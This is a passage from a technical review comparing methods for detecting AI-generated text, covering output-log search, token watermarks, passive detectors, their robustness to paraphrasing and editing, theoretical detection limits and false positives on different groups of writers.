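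A popular chatbot produces far more than 15 million outputs. The paper cites about 2 billion visits a month to ChatGPT in 2023, and at one output per visit a log would reach 15 billion entries in under eight months. As the log grew from 1 million to 15 million entries, the detection rate fell by about 0.9 points per tenfold increase on books and 8.2 points on Wikipedia. At that pace, it would fall to roughly 95% on books and 56% on Wikipedia at 15 billion entries. The Wikipedia figure is about the same as the green list watermark's detection rate after the strongest paraphrase. This extrapolation is only an illustration, since the measurements cover little more than one tenfold increase and nobody knows whether the trend continues.

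The provider can reduce the problem by searching less of the log. Krishna and colleagues suggest, but did not test, letting the user restrict the search to a period. A teacher, for example, could search only the weeks between setting an essay and collecting it. Krishna and colleagues also note that search engines have better ways of ranking close matches than BM25, a basic tool, but they did not test those either.

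Short texts are harder to find. The researchers cut paraphrased texts to their first few words and searched for them in a log of 2 million outputs. With 20 words, BM25 found fewer than a quarter of them. The rate rose steeply with length and began to level off at about 50 words. Their other experiments left out anything shorter than 50 tokens, so the high figures in the table apply to paragraphs, not single sentences.

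Searching stored outputs also detects fewer texts when someone paraphrases them repeatedly. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) found that the search recognised nearly all of a small model's texts after one paraphrase and fewer than about 60% after several, while the detection rate for the green-list watermark fell below 20%.

### How much text the watermark needs

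In their second paper of 2023, Kirchenbauer and colleagues replied that a detection rate at one length describes a watermark poorly, because the evidence accumulates as the text gets longer. Their formula for the length needed is T = z²(1 − γ) / (ε²γ), where ε is the surplus of green tokens over chance. With a threshold of z = 4 and γ = 0.25, this comes to 48/ε², so a surplus of 50% needs 192 tokens and a surplus of 20% needs 1,200. At these lengths the average text only just reaches the threshold, so about half of all texts would still fall short. To catch 95% of them, the average has to be about 1.6 standard deviations above the threshold, which takes roughly twice as many tokens, or 380 for the larger surplus and 2,400 for the smaller.

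The formula helps explain the low figures in the first comparison. A detection rate of 55.8% at 1% false positives corresponds to an average z of about 2.5. With γ = 0.5 and 300 tokens, that means about 57% of the tokens were green after the strongest paraphrase, compared with 50% by chance. With the same surplus in texts of 1,000 tokens, the average z would be about 4.5 and the detection rate about 98%. The real rate would be lower, because this estimate assumes that every paraphrase keeps an equal surplus, and some keep much less.

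Kirchenbauer and colleagues then compared log search with their watermark on texts more than three times as long. LLaMA-7B, an open model from early 2023, wrote news-like texts of 1,000 tokens, and two models paraphrased them. The paraphrases averaged about 800 tokens from DIPPER, at a moderate setting, and about 300 from GPT-3.5. Log search with BM25 still equalled or beat the watermark on both sets of paraphrases, though the extra length let the watermark catch up in some cases.

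Text length affects watermark detection much more than log search. In experiments, watermark detection improved steadily with more tokens, while log search improved less or even got worse. But log search needs less text, and it is much better at detecting a paraphrased 100-word product review.

The paper's best-known result comes from fourteen graduate students who rewrote watermarked answers to try to remove the mark. The three who did best won $100 gift cards. The researchers used P-SP to check that the students had kept the meaning. On average, detecting the watermark in the rewritten text at z = 4 took about 800 tokens. By the formula, the rewritten text still had about 24% more green tokens than expected by chance, or 31 in every hundred.

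Several features of the experiment's design favoured the watermark. The researchers set δ to 4 instead of their usual 2, which multiplies the weight of each green token by about 55, after finding that Vicuna, the chat model they used, carried a weaker mark than models without chat training. They also kept only answers with a z-score above 9 before rewriting, because they thought a faint mark would leave the students little to remove. Readers noticed the stronger watermark and preferred the answer without it in 109 of 177 comparisons.

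The 800 tokens also combine several answers by the same student. The instructions asked for answers of 200 to 300 words, so a single rewritten answer would usually have been too short. A teacher could pool one student's work from a whole term, but a moderator looking at one comment could not. Results also varied widely between students. The watermark was detectable in two students' text after about 250 tokens, while one strong rewriter escaped detection because the researchers did not have enough of that student's text.

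Kirchenbauer and colleagues did not run log search on the students' texts. Their study therefore supports the claim that a strong watermark can survive careful human rewriting, but it doesn't show that a watermark detects rewritten text better than log search does. The students stayed close to the original meaning, with P-SP scores far above the level that marks an expert paraphrase. Log search depends on preserved meaning, so it might well have recognised their answers individually.

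### Documents that are only partly machine-written

People often paste a few generated paragraphs into their own writing. Kirchenbauer and colleagues simulated this with 1,000-token documents in which 25% or 10% of the text was unaltered model output, inserted in one piece or three. At false positive rates below 10%, the watermark detected these documents better than a search of stored outputs did, and its lead was largest when only 10% of the text came from the model.

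The ordinary z-score struggles with such documents, because the human text dilutes the surplus. Suppose that 60% of the tokens in the marked passages are green, and γ is 0.25. In a document with 100 marked tokens and 900 human ones, the detector expects to count 60 + 225 = 285 green tokens, compared with 250 by chance. That gives a z of only 2.6. The paper therefore introduces a second detector, WinMax, which computes the z-score of every continuous stretch of the document and reports the highest:

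z_max = max_{i<j} [(p_j − p_i) − γ(j − i)] / √(γ(1 − γ)(j − i)),

where p_k is the number of green tokens among the first k. If the 100 marked tokens stand together, the stretch that contains just them has a z of 8.1. In three separate pieces of about 33 tokens, each reaches only about 4.6. Trying so many stretches also raises the scores of human text, so the operator has to set a higher threshold, using human documents as a guide. WinMax did much better than the plain z-score when 10% of the document carried the mark, and about the same in the milder cases.

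The researchers gave log search no such help. They compared the whole document with whole stored outputs, which almost guarantees a poor score under the overlap formula. Suppose two unrelated texts of 1,000 words share 40% of their words by chance. If 100 words of a document come from a stored output, the two share those 100 plus 40% of the other 900, so the overlap is 0.46. The system has to tell this from the 0.40 of a human document, even though 100 words match the log exactly.

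The same formula may distort the paper's results on length. The researchers tested log search on shorter texts by submitting only the opening of a document while keeping the full output in the log. With this formula, the first 200 words of a 1,000-word output can score at most 0.33, even if they are unchanged. If the researchers kept the original formula for this test, it is partly responsible for the low scores of short texts.

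An obvious remedy is to have log search work on passages, as WinMax does for the watermark. The provider would cut each stored output and the submitted document into overlapping passages, then look for the best match between a stored passage and a submitted one. With passages of 100 tokens that start every 50, an output of 1,000 tokens gives 19 passages, and the index holds about twice as much text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues argue that storing every opening segment of every output would be unrealistic, but storing these passages would take far less space. Neither they nor Krishna and colleagues tested this method.

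The remedy should work for unaltered passages. An appendix by Krishna and colleagues gives some evidence, from a log of 2 million book-like outputs and a false positive rate of 1%. BM25 with the whole-output index found 86.2% of passages when they submitted half of an output unchanged, and 94.7% when they joined halves of two different outputs. A search for exact runs of words would have found all of these, because the provider has every one on file. The misses therefore come from the index and the scoring.

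The higher rate for the joined halves also fits the formula. Half an output on its own scores 0.67. Two joined halves make a full-length text, which scores 0.70 against either source if unrelated texts share 40% of their words.

Paraphrased passages are much harder to find. In the same appendix, when the researchers also paraphrased the halves, BM25 found 56.1% to 72.6% of the texts, depending on how they cut and joined the halves. It found 98.2% of complete paraphrased outputs. The joined texts were still easier to find than the documents in the other paper, since at least half of each came from one stored output and none contained human writing.

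Searching by passage could help here by removing unrelated text from the comparison, but shorter passages are also easier to match by accident. Comparing 19 passages with 19 others takes 361 comparisons instead of one, so the threshold has to rise. A 33-token passage is also shorter than the 50 tokens at which BM25 begins to do well on paraphrases. Passage indexing would probably remove the watermark's lead on copied text, but it is unclear whether it would do so on text that someone has both paraphrased and mixed with other writing. A test of this would need to include the watermark, because Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested it only on unaltered passages.

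### Newer models and newer watermarks

The direct comparisons so far involve models from 2019 to 2023. Today's models leave less room for a watermark because further training tends to make them more certain of the next token. Kirchenbauer and colleagues saw signs of this in 2023 when they compared three models of similar size. Vicuna, the only one trained to follow instructions, usually had the weakest watermark, and the watermark was weaker still in computer code and legal text. Log search doesn't depend in the same way on uncertainty about the next token, and it doesn't need machine prose to differ from human prose in general. But it does need the outputs to differ from what people write on the same subject, so the problem with GPT-3.5 and Wikipedia applies here too.

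Recent watermarks are not clearly easier to detect in paraphrased text than the green list was in 2023. Te Lintelo and colleagues tested a watermark for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network. Paraphrasing the text once by machine cut the detection rate to 34.9% on one model and 57.0% on another. The detector flagged at most 1.1% of unmarked texts put through the same paraphraser. The paraphrases largely kept the meaning, since each was far closer to its original than a second answer to the same prompt was.

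Results for the green list vary widely. *AliMark* (2026), which proposes a rival watermark, reports that the green list found 0.2% of texts by the small model gemma-3-1B after a DIPPER paraphrase, at a false positive rate of 1%, down from all of them before it. The detection rate after the paraphrase is lower than the false positive rate on human text, so a few human texts with unusually high scores probably set the threshold. The AUC was 63.3%, which suggests that some of the mark remained. Krishna and colleagues had measured detection rates of 51% to 57% with the same paraphraser at its strongest setting. The texts, models and paraphrase settings differ, so these figures can't replace a new test of both methods on the same outputs.

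### Matching the content or the author

A watermark detector tests how the software chose its words, but log search compares meaning, so it could confuse texts by two authors who say the same thing. Krishna and colleagues set their threshold using human answers and included other models' answers only in the log, so their results don't show how often log search would mistake another model's answer for one of the provider's own.

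A search of stored outputs can flag an answer from a different company's model. That may not matter to a teacher who forbids all chatbots, but it matters a great deal to a provider that has to establish whether its own model wrote a defamatory article. A watermark has an advantage for the provider's purpose, as long as enough of it survives the rewriting.

The same weakness can lead to accusations against people who wrote their own text. Sadasivan and colleagues had a model paraphrase human-written passages, which put the paraphrases in the log, and then submitted the originals. Log search flagged every one. They present this as a way to frame someone, but it could also happen by accident. A student who writes an essay and asks a chatbot to suggest a better version may be flagged for handing in the original. A watermark test would not flag that essay, because the student chose the words.

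Passages a model has memorised, such as the Gettysburg Address, cause false matches too. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the provider also search the model's training data, and treat a text found in both the stored outputs and the training data as a probable quotation. This would help with famous speeches, but not with the student's essay, which was never in the training data.

*WaterPool* (Huang and Wan, 2024) combines the two methods. Most watermark detectors have to recover the right random numbers before they can test a text, and a green-list detector can't recover them when someone has edited the preceding tokens. WaterPool instead gives every output its own random key. To test a text, it searches by meaning for the output the text may have come from, takes that output's key, and checks for the mark.

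If the detector searches for the key, a paraphrase can change the preceding tokens without hiding it. When the text is another model's answer to the same question, the search may still lead to a key, but the text should not carry the matching mark. Huang and Wan report that this method improved the green list watermark by 12.73% and two other watermarks by 20.27% and 7.27%. But the number of keys to search grows with every output, so the provider again has to keep a record of everything the model writes.

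## Can a detector do as well without the provider's help?

Passive detectors can often do as well as watermarks on unedited text from current models. The best ones now recognise nearly all ordinary machine prose and rarely flag human writing. They do worse on scientific writing, on imitations of a particular author and on text that someone has rewritten. In the best direct comparison with watermarks, neither method was consistently better on unedited text, and the passive detectors did better on paraphrased text. The clearer advantage of watermarks is that their false positive rate depends much less on who wrote the text.

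### What passive detectors measure

The oldest method, stylometry, counts features of style, such as common words, stock phrases and the rhythm of sentences. *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods* (Shportko and Verbitsky, 2026) uses five features: average word length, variety of vocabulary, frequency of punctuation, the share of very common words such as "the", and the standard deviation of sentence length. The last measures rhythm, which is useful because people tend to vary their sentence length more than models do. Sentences of 5, 30 and 13 words have the same average length as sentences of 15, 17 and 16, but a standard deviation of about 10 instead of 1.

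Likelihood tests measure how predictable a text is to a language model. DetectGPT, which compares a text with altered copies of it, works best with access to the model that wrote the text, but Binoculars, from 2024, needs no such access. It runs two similar open models over the text and computes a ratio, which Bahri and Wieting (2025), in *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models*, write as

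B = Σ_i ln p₁(y_i) / Σ_i Σ_v p₁(v) ln p₂(v).

Here y_i is the token at position i, and p₁(v) and p₂(v) are the probabilities that the two models give to each possible token v at that position. The numerator measures how improbable the actual words are under the first model, and the denominator measures how improbable the first model's predictions are under the second. The table shows the calculation using the four words for cold weather from earlier, with made-up probabilities for the second model.

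| Word | p₁ | p₂ | −ln p₁ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| grey | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| overcast | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| gloomy | 0.15 | 0.25 | 1.90 |
| cloudy | 0.05 | 0.25 | 3.00 |

Suppose every word in a text is a choice like this one. Leaving out the minus signs, the denominator is 1.36 per word. A machine that picks words in the first model's proportions averages 1.14 in the numerator, so its text scores 0.84. A person who writes "grey" and "overcast" 35% of the time each, "gloomy" 20% and "cloudy" 10% averages 1.34 and scores 0.99. The detector flags texts that score below a threshold, usually 0.901.

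A model that answers a strange question will use improbable words, which a test based on the numerator alone would classify as human writing. Dividing by the denominator helps correct for this because the denominator also rises when the context makes the next word hard to predict.

Trained classifiers, which learn from examples of human and AI text, often start from RoBERTa, an open language model from 2019. RADAR trains a classifier together with a paraphraser that learns to fool it, so the classifier trains on progressively harder examples. Pangram, a commercial classifier, uses hard negative mining, in which its makers find human texts that the current version misclassifies and train the next version on them. GPTZero, another commercial detector, relies on how surprising the words are and how much that surprise varies within the text.

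General-purpose chatbots can now detect AI-written prose too. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) asked models to judge whether a text's prose, and separately its ideas, came from a person or an AI. Accuracy on prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to 75% for GPT-5.2 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. Three other frontier models scored 98% to 99% on the cases where they could be compared with Pangram 4.1, which scored 98%.

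### From early failures to current results

The first detectors for chatbot text did badly. Krishna and colleagues found in 2023 that paraphrasing cut DetectGPT's detection rate from 70.3% to 4.6%, at a 1% false positive rate. When Sadasivan and colleagues paraphrased texts repeatedly, DetectGPT's AUC fell from 0.965 to 0.252. An AUC below 0.5 means it usually rated the paraphrases as more human than real human writing. OpenAI withdrew its own classifier in July 2023 because of its low accuracy. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) cites a 2023 test of 14 tools, none of which reached 80% accuracy.

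Commercial detectors have done much better in independent tests since then. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020 in six genres, from restaurant reviews to novels. They had four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, write a counterpart to each. The table gives the range of error rates across genres and, for missed AI texts, also across models.

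| Detector | Human text flagged | Machine text missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pangram | 0–0.8% | 0–2% |
| OriginalityAI | 0–2.2% | 0–4.5% |
| GPTZero | 0–2.4% | 0–7% |
| RoBERTa classifier trained on GPT-2 | 31–78% | 0.5–51% |

These figures somewhat overstate the detectors' performance, because Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each detector and genre using the same texts. Pangram's threshold ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1 for novels. However, they report that Pangram's results on longer passages also held up with thresholds they had not tuned this way. The open RoBERTa classifier, trained only on text from a 2019 model, shows how quickly a detector goes out of date.

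Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the detector versions available in June 2026, using each detector's default verdict. It collected 495 passages from before 2022, each about 500 words long, by 99 published authors. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote passages either from a simple prompt or by imitating one of the authors after seeing five samples of that author's work.

| Text | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
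| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human, wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Machine, simple prompt, missed | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Machine, imitating an author, missed | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| Machine, imitating a scientist, missed | 25% | 24% | 29% |

Even with no false positives in 495 passages, the true rate could be as high as 0.6%, and possibly higher because the passages come in groups of five by the same author. The results are still far better than those of 2023. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also ranked Pangram first of seven detectors, followed by GPTZero, with open likelihood tests such as Binoculars below all the commercial detectors.

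Passive detectors are still weak on science and mathematics. *SnapJudge* (2026) tested Pangram 4 on passages in the style of mathematics papers, written by two newly released models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram 4 labelled between 11% and 25% of them as AI or mixed, depending on the model and the kind of passage. The paper's own detectors, built for such text, also did worse on the new models. Its text detector found 27% of GPT-6 Astra's proofs, and 65% after it was retrained on data that included only about 1.5% new-model examples. A passive detector can therefore recover from the release of a new model, but only after its makers have collected that model's text, whereas a watermark detector needs no such update.

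Some people can also recognise machine text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), five experienced users of language models judged 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong about only one. They noticed words that models use often, and also more specific patterns. For example, o1-pro tended to put the names of real people into articles where other models made names up. Most readers are much worse at this. Shportko and Verbitsky cite a study in which more than 130 people identified machine text correctly only 24% of the time. Hiring five expert readers for each text would also be far too expensive for a university or a social network.

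### What is left after a paraphrase

There is less independent evidence on rewritten text, and the results conflict. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram still caught nearly all machine text after a commercial tool had rewritten it to sound human, while the other detectors became less reliable. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) ran a similar test on research abstracts, and both Pangram and GPTZero missed more than 96% of the rewritten AI versions. The studies used different kinds of text and different versions of the detectors. Detectors and rewriting tools both keep changing, so neither result is likely to hold for long.

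Shportko and Verbitsky compared the three kinds of detector on 201 human texts and 201 machine texts that a commercial tool had paraphrased. They report the F1 score, which combines the share of machine texts a detector finds with the share of the texts it flags that are machine-written.

| Detector | Before paraphrase | After paraphrase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five style features | 0.72 | 0.67 |
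| Binoculars | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| RoBERTa classifier | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| All three combined | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The style features seem to hold up best, but none of the scores after the paraphrase is useful. Flagging every text in this balanced sample would catch all the machine texts and be right half the time, giving an F1 of 0.67.

Detectors may also recognise the paraphraser's style instead of the original model's. In *Mitigating Paraphrase Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors via Paraphrase Inversion*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025) included 500 machine paraphrases of human Reddit comments in their test and counted them as human. Binoculars got an AUC of 0.77 and RADAR got 0.62. The researchers then trained a model to reconstruct the original text from a paraphrase, and ran the detectors on its reconstructions whenever a text looked paraphrased. This raised the AUC of Binoculars to 0.89,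 which by the earlier conversion is still too low to catch most machine texts at a 1% false positive rate.

### Watermarks and passive detectors on the same texts

No published test seems to compare a watermark with a current commercial detector on the same texts. The closest test is by Bahri and Wieting of Google DeepMind, who used research detectors and two open 7-billion-parameter models, Gemma and Mistral. The models answered about 10,000 prompts, a mix of general instructions and questions from a Reddit forum. The human texts were people's answers to the same prompts, and the main results use the first 100 tokens of each text.

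The table gives four of their comparisons. "Accuracy" is the average of the true positive rate and the share of human texts that a detector does not flag. "Low-error AUC" covers only false positive rates up to 1% and is scaled so that random guessing scores 50. The figures for passive detectors come from texts with the Gumbel-max watermark.

| Test | Gumbel-max | Green list, δ = 2 | Binoculars | Trained classifier |
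| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy: Gemma, instructions | 90.4 | 80.6 | 93.1 | 86.0 |
| Accuracy: Mistral, Reddit questions | 99.1 | 94.2 | 67.9 | 94.4 |
| Low-error AUC: Gemma, instructions | 78.9 | 60.2 | 56.5 | 92.4 |
| Low-error AUC: Gemma, Reddit questions | 79.3 | 59.7 | 98.8 | 100.0 |

The ranking changes with the model, the prompts and the measure. On Gemma's answers to instructions, Binoculars is more accurate than the Gumbel-max watermark but does much worse when false positives must be rare. On Mistral's answers, the watermark beats every passive detector. One likely reason is that Gemma's next-token distribution has less entropy than Mistral's, which leaves less room for a watermark and makes Gemma's text look unusually predictable. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a simple likelihood test also did better on prompts where Gemma's output had more entropy,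 at least at telling Gemma's text from Mistral's.

Bahri and Wieting trained their classifier on unwatermarked text from the model they wanted to detect, using questions from the same Reddit forum as the test, so its score of 100.0 is for text similar to its training data. But anyone who can use a model can collect its output, so training such a classifier doesn't require the provider's help.

The two methods make different mistakes, and combining them worked better than using either alone. On Gemma's answers to instructions, a simple formula that combined the Gumbel-max and classifier scores reached 98.3% accuracy, compared with 90.4% for the watermark alone and 86.0% for the classifier alone. The gain was largest on the 20% of prompts with the lowest entropy, where accuracy rose from about 75% with the watermark alone to over 95%.

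After Gemini 1.5 Pro had paraphrased the texts, the watermarks did little better than chance, while the passive detectors were still right about 70% to 80% of the time. This is the best evidence that a passive detector can keep working after a watermark fails. But the texts were short, which hurts a watermark most, and the human texts were not paraphrased, so the passive detectors may have picked up Gemini's style. The result reversed for the likelihood tests when Bahri and Wieting replaced random tokens. Those tests failed completely, because a single absurd word can make a whole passage improbable, though the trained classifier held up well.

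Liang and colleagues ran a smaller comparison with seven watermarks and a RoBERTa classifier. After a moderate paraphrase, both the classifier and the watermark's own detector missed fewer than 7% of the texts. For two fragile watermarks, the classifier detected far more texts than the watermark detector did, and for one sturdier watermark it detected fewer. The negative examples came from ChatGPT instead of people, though, so the classifier may have learned only to distinguish ChatGPT's text from that of the small model OPT-1.3B.

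### Is there a limit to passive detection?

Sadasivan and colleagues argue that passive detection must get harder as models come to write more like people. Their theorem uses the total variation distance, TV, between machine and human text:

TV = ½ Σ_x |p_M(x) − p_H(x)|,

where p_M(x) and p_H(x) are the probabilities that a machine and a human produce the text x. TV is 0 if both produce every text equally often, and 1 if no text could come from both.

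For any detector and threshold, TV limits the gap between the true positive rate and the false positive rate. The true positive rate can therefore be at most the false positive rate plus TV, and never more than 1. Plotted against the false positive rate, this limit rises in a straight line from TV to 1 and then stays flat. The area under it is

AUC ≤ (1 − TV)(1 + TV)/2 + TV = ½ + TV − TV²/2.

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine texts is 0.5, no detector can have an AUC above 0.875 or find more than 51% of machine texts at a 1% false positive rate. A detector can find 90% at that rate only if TV is at least 0.89. When half of the texts come from machines, even the best detector misclassifies (1 − TV)/2 of all texts (*Who Wrote This?*, 2026), which is a quarter when TV is 0.5.

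The theorem is sound, but it doesn't establish how large the total variation distance between human and machine text is, or whether it is shrinking. Sadasivan and colleagues estimated this distance for four sizes of GPT-2 and found that larger models came closer to human text. To make the calculation possible, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups instead of words. Grouping can only lower the measured distance, so the true distance may be much larger and may not follow the same trend.

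Current detectors give a better idea of TV, which must be at least as large as their true positive rate minus their false positive rate. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram caught all 297 passages written from simple prompts and flagged no human text, so TV must be close to 1 for text of that kind and length. For imitations of an author, it appears to be at least about 0.9. Chatbot text in the default style is therefore still easy to tell from human text, even though chatbots are far more capable than GPT-2. The theorem doesn't settle whether this will remain true, and the imitation results show that a prompt alone can bring chatbot text closer to human text.

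Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that a detector can often look at more than one text. If every text comes independently from the same source, TV for the whole collection approaches 1 as the collection grows. To reach an AUC of A, the number of texts must be at least of the order of

(1/TV²) ln(1/(1 − A)),

where TV is the distance for a single text. Suppose that 55% of a bot's posts contain some feature, compared with 45% of a person's, and nothing else differs. TV for one post is then 0.1, and no detector can get an AUC above 0.6. With 100 posts, simply counting the feature gives an AUC of about 0.92, and with 400 it gives more than 0.99.

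This reply works well for social media accounts but less well for a teacher with one essay. A longer essay helps in a similar way, since extra text can't make the best possible detector worse. But the sentences in one essay are not independent samples, and *Who Wrote This?* points out that more text does not guarantee zero error.

A watermark gets around the theorem by deliberately raising TV, as Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge. Even if a model wrote exactly like a person, a watermark would make some word choices more common than others for a given key, so someone with the key could tell the model's text from a person's. A passive detector has no key, so a watermark such as Gumbel-max doesn't help it. Paraphrasing the text lowers TV again.

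Log search does not depend on TV at all, because it looks for one particular stored text.

### False positives depend on the writer

In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues found that seven detectors flagged as machine-written an average of 61.3% of essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. Likelihood tests are especially prone to this error because a writer with a smaller vocabulary tends to choose more predictable words.

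Garland argues that better engineering can't fully remove the problem. Applied to one group of writers, the same inequality gives

false positive rate for the group ≥ true positive rate − TV for the group,

where TV is now the distance between machine text and that group's writing. If a detector finds 95% of machine texts and the distance for a group is 0.8, it must flag at least 15% of that group's own work. In Garland's example, a tenth of students write at a distance of only 0.05 from machine text. A detector that finds 80% of machine essays would then wrongly flag at least 7.5% of essays across the whole university.

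Garland chose these numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured the distances for real students. The near-zero error rates on published authors suggest that few professional writers produce text so close to a machine's. But they provide little evidence about students writing in a second language, because Epoch AI tested well-known authors and Jabarian and Imas broke their results down by genre. Garland cites a 2026 evaluation in which Hadra and colleagues included people learning English and concluded that current detectors are unsuitable for settling who wrote a text.

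False positive rates also vary by genre. In Epoch AI's test, Originality.ai wrongly flagged 10% of the fiction but only 1% of the blogs and scientific writing. The rates can vary even more with which verdicts are counted. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very low false positive rates when it counted only essays that GPTZero and Pangram labelled "AI". When it also counted "mixed" verdicts and GPTZero's less confident ones, GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold. The risk for each applicant was higher than the rate per essay, since one person submits several essays. At 0.5% per essay, for example, an applicant with five essays would have about a 2.5% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent.

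A watermark's false positives are easier to predict than a passive detector's, because the key has nothing to do with the writer or their first language. With exact tests, a provider can set the false positive rate at about one in 100,000. The chance of at least one false positive among five essays would then be about one in 20,000. No passive detector has been shown to have a rate that low, and showing it would take hundreds of thousands of human texts from every group and genre the detector is meant to judge.

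Light editing by a model also affects watermarks differently from detectors that work without the provider's help. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Pangram flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but 64% of them after a model had lightly edited them. GPTZero flagged 38% of the edited abstracts. A school that bans all AI help may want these flags, while one that allows proofreading would consider them false positives. A watermark would usually be weaker in such text, because the model chose only a few of the words.

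A watermark detector's errors are more predictable, but it recognises only text from models whose providers add the mark and share a way to test for it. Someone checking an essay seldom knows which model the student might have used, and open models can run without any watermark. A passive detector can check text from any model, although its error rate on a new model is unknown until somebody tests it.

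## How much light editing does a watermark withstand?

A useful watermark has to survive at least the edits anyone can make without a language model, such as replacing, deleting or adding a few words, or cutting a text short. In a few hundred words of ordinary prose, watermarks with a short context usually survive when someone changes one word in ten, and often when someone changes one in five. Changing one word in five removes about two thirds of the evidence for a watermark whose seed depends on all of the last four tokens. Truncation does little harm at any context width.

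### What a replaced token costs

Suppose someone replaces each token of a text with probability p, independently of the others. A token still counts as evidence only if it and the h tokens before it are unchanged, because the detector needs those h tokens to rebuild the green list. The probability of this is (1 − p)^(h+1). Every other token is green with probability γ, as in unmarked text. The surplus of green tokens therefore shrinks by this factor on average, while the length of the text, and with it the standard deviation, stays the same. The average score after the edits is

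z′ = z(1 − p)^(h+1).

The earlier example of 200 tokens had 90 green tokens, 40 more than expected by chance, which gave a z-score of 6.5. If someone replaces a fifth of the tokens, this surplus falls to about 32 with a fixed green list, 26 with a context width of 1, and 13 with a context width of 4.

Similar reasoning gives the score after other edits. Deleting a share p of the tokens also shortens the text, which reduces the noise, so z falls only to z(1 − p)^(h+1/2). Inserting a new token after a share p of the tokens reduces z to z(1 − p)^h / √(1 + p). Cutting a share p off the end reduces it to z√(1 − p), whatever the context width. The table shows the average score when each edit affects 20% of the example text.

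| Edit | h = 0 | h = 1 | h = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replacement | 5.2 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| Deletion | 5.8 | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| Insertion | 5.9 | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| Truncation | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

A detector with a 1% false positive rate flags texts with a z above about 2.3. If scores vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1, it would still detect over 99% of the texts after replacement when h = 0, 97% when h = 1 and 42% when h = 4.

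The formula assumes that the edits are scattered at random, that the editor doesn't know the key and that every token carries the same amount of evidence. Real edits can remove less evidence than the formula predicts. If someone rewrites 40 consecutive tokens, a watermark with h = 4 loses only 44 tokens of evidence, compared with about 134 when the 40 edits are scattered. Real edits can also remove more, because one word may consist of several tokens, and because people tend to replace words that have good alternatives. The mark is strongest in those words because several tokens were likely there when the model generated the text.

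### The trade over context width

The best context width by this formula is zero, which means a fixed green list. Zhao, Ananth and colleagues (2023) chose a fixed list for this reason in *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* and named the scheme Unigram. They also considered the worst case, in which the edits fall where they do the most damage. Replacing a token can lower the green count by at most one with a fixed list and by at most two with h = 1. An editor who knew which tokens were green would therefore have to replace at least 16 tokens to push the example text below z = 4 with a fixed list, and at least 8 with h = 1. Zhao and colleagues prove a bound that also covers insertions and deletions, and conclude that Unigram is twice as robust as the original scheme. Unigram also did better than the original in their tests of synonym replacement, random deletion and word swapping.

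The drawback is that outsiders can learn the pattern more easily. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a fixed scheme has one green list to discover, a scheme with a width of 1 has 50,000, and one with a width of 2 has 2.5 billion. Someone who learns the lists can forge the watermark and make the provider appear responsible for text its model never wrote. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this tradeoff but consider robustness more important in practice. They suggest that the provider change the list from time to time. Gu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, trained models on watermarked text until they produced the watermark themselves, and found that a scheme with a width of 2 was harder to learn than those with smaller widths.

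*Enhancing LLM Watermark Resilience Against Both Scrubbing and Spoofing Attacks* (Shen, Huang and Wan, 2025) measured how the width of a watermark's context affects both detection after paraphrasing and resistance to forgery. Widening the context from 3 tokens to 6 reduced the share of paraphrased news texts detected at a 1% false positive rate from 92.1% to 71.0%. It also reduced the share of forged texts that passed as genuine, measured at a stricter threshold, from 98% to 13%.

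The watermarks in that comparison withstand edits better than their widths suggest. They compute a pseudorandom number for each token in the context and use only the smallest as the seed, so changing another token often leaves the seed intact. Under the same assumptions as before, with h = 4 and a fifth of the tokens replaced, about 57% of the evidence survives instead of 33%. Shen and colleagues' own scheme, SEEK, goes further by allowing only a few different numbers. Several tokens in the context therefore often share a number, and any of them can restore that part of the green list. With a width of 6, SEEK detected 96.0% of the same paraphrased texts and let through only 10% of the forgeries. A careful design can therefore considerably reduce the trade-off between withstanding edits and resisting forgery.

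A watermark can also avoid this problem by ignoring the preceding tokens and taking its random numbers from a long secret sequence. The detector then looks for the best alignment between the text and the sequence, allowing for insertions and deletions. Kuditipudi and colleagues proposed this scheme, and the evidence on it conflicts. Liang and colleagues detected 99.1% of texts after synonym replacement, while Luan and colleagues never detected more than 70%. The lower figure is partly due to a threshold that was stricter than intended, which flagged only 0.25% of unmarked texts instead of 1%. Detection was also slow, taking 24 seconds for a 500-token text compared with about 0.1 seconds for a simple green list.

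### Measured losses

*WeaveMark* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests context width most directly. Its multi-bit watermark hides a 16-bit message in 200 tokens, and the table gives the share of texts from which the whole message was recovered. Recovering the message is harder than detecting that a mark is present.

| Edit | h = 2 | h = 3 | h = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.0% | 99.2% | 99.1% |
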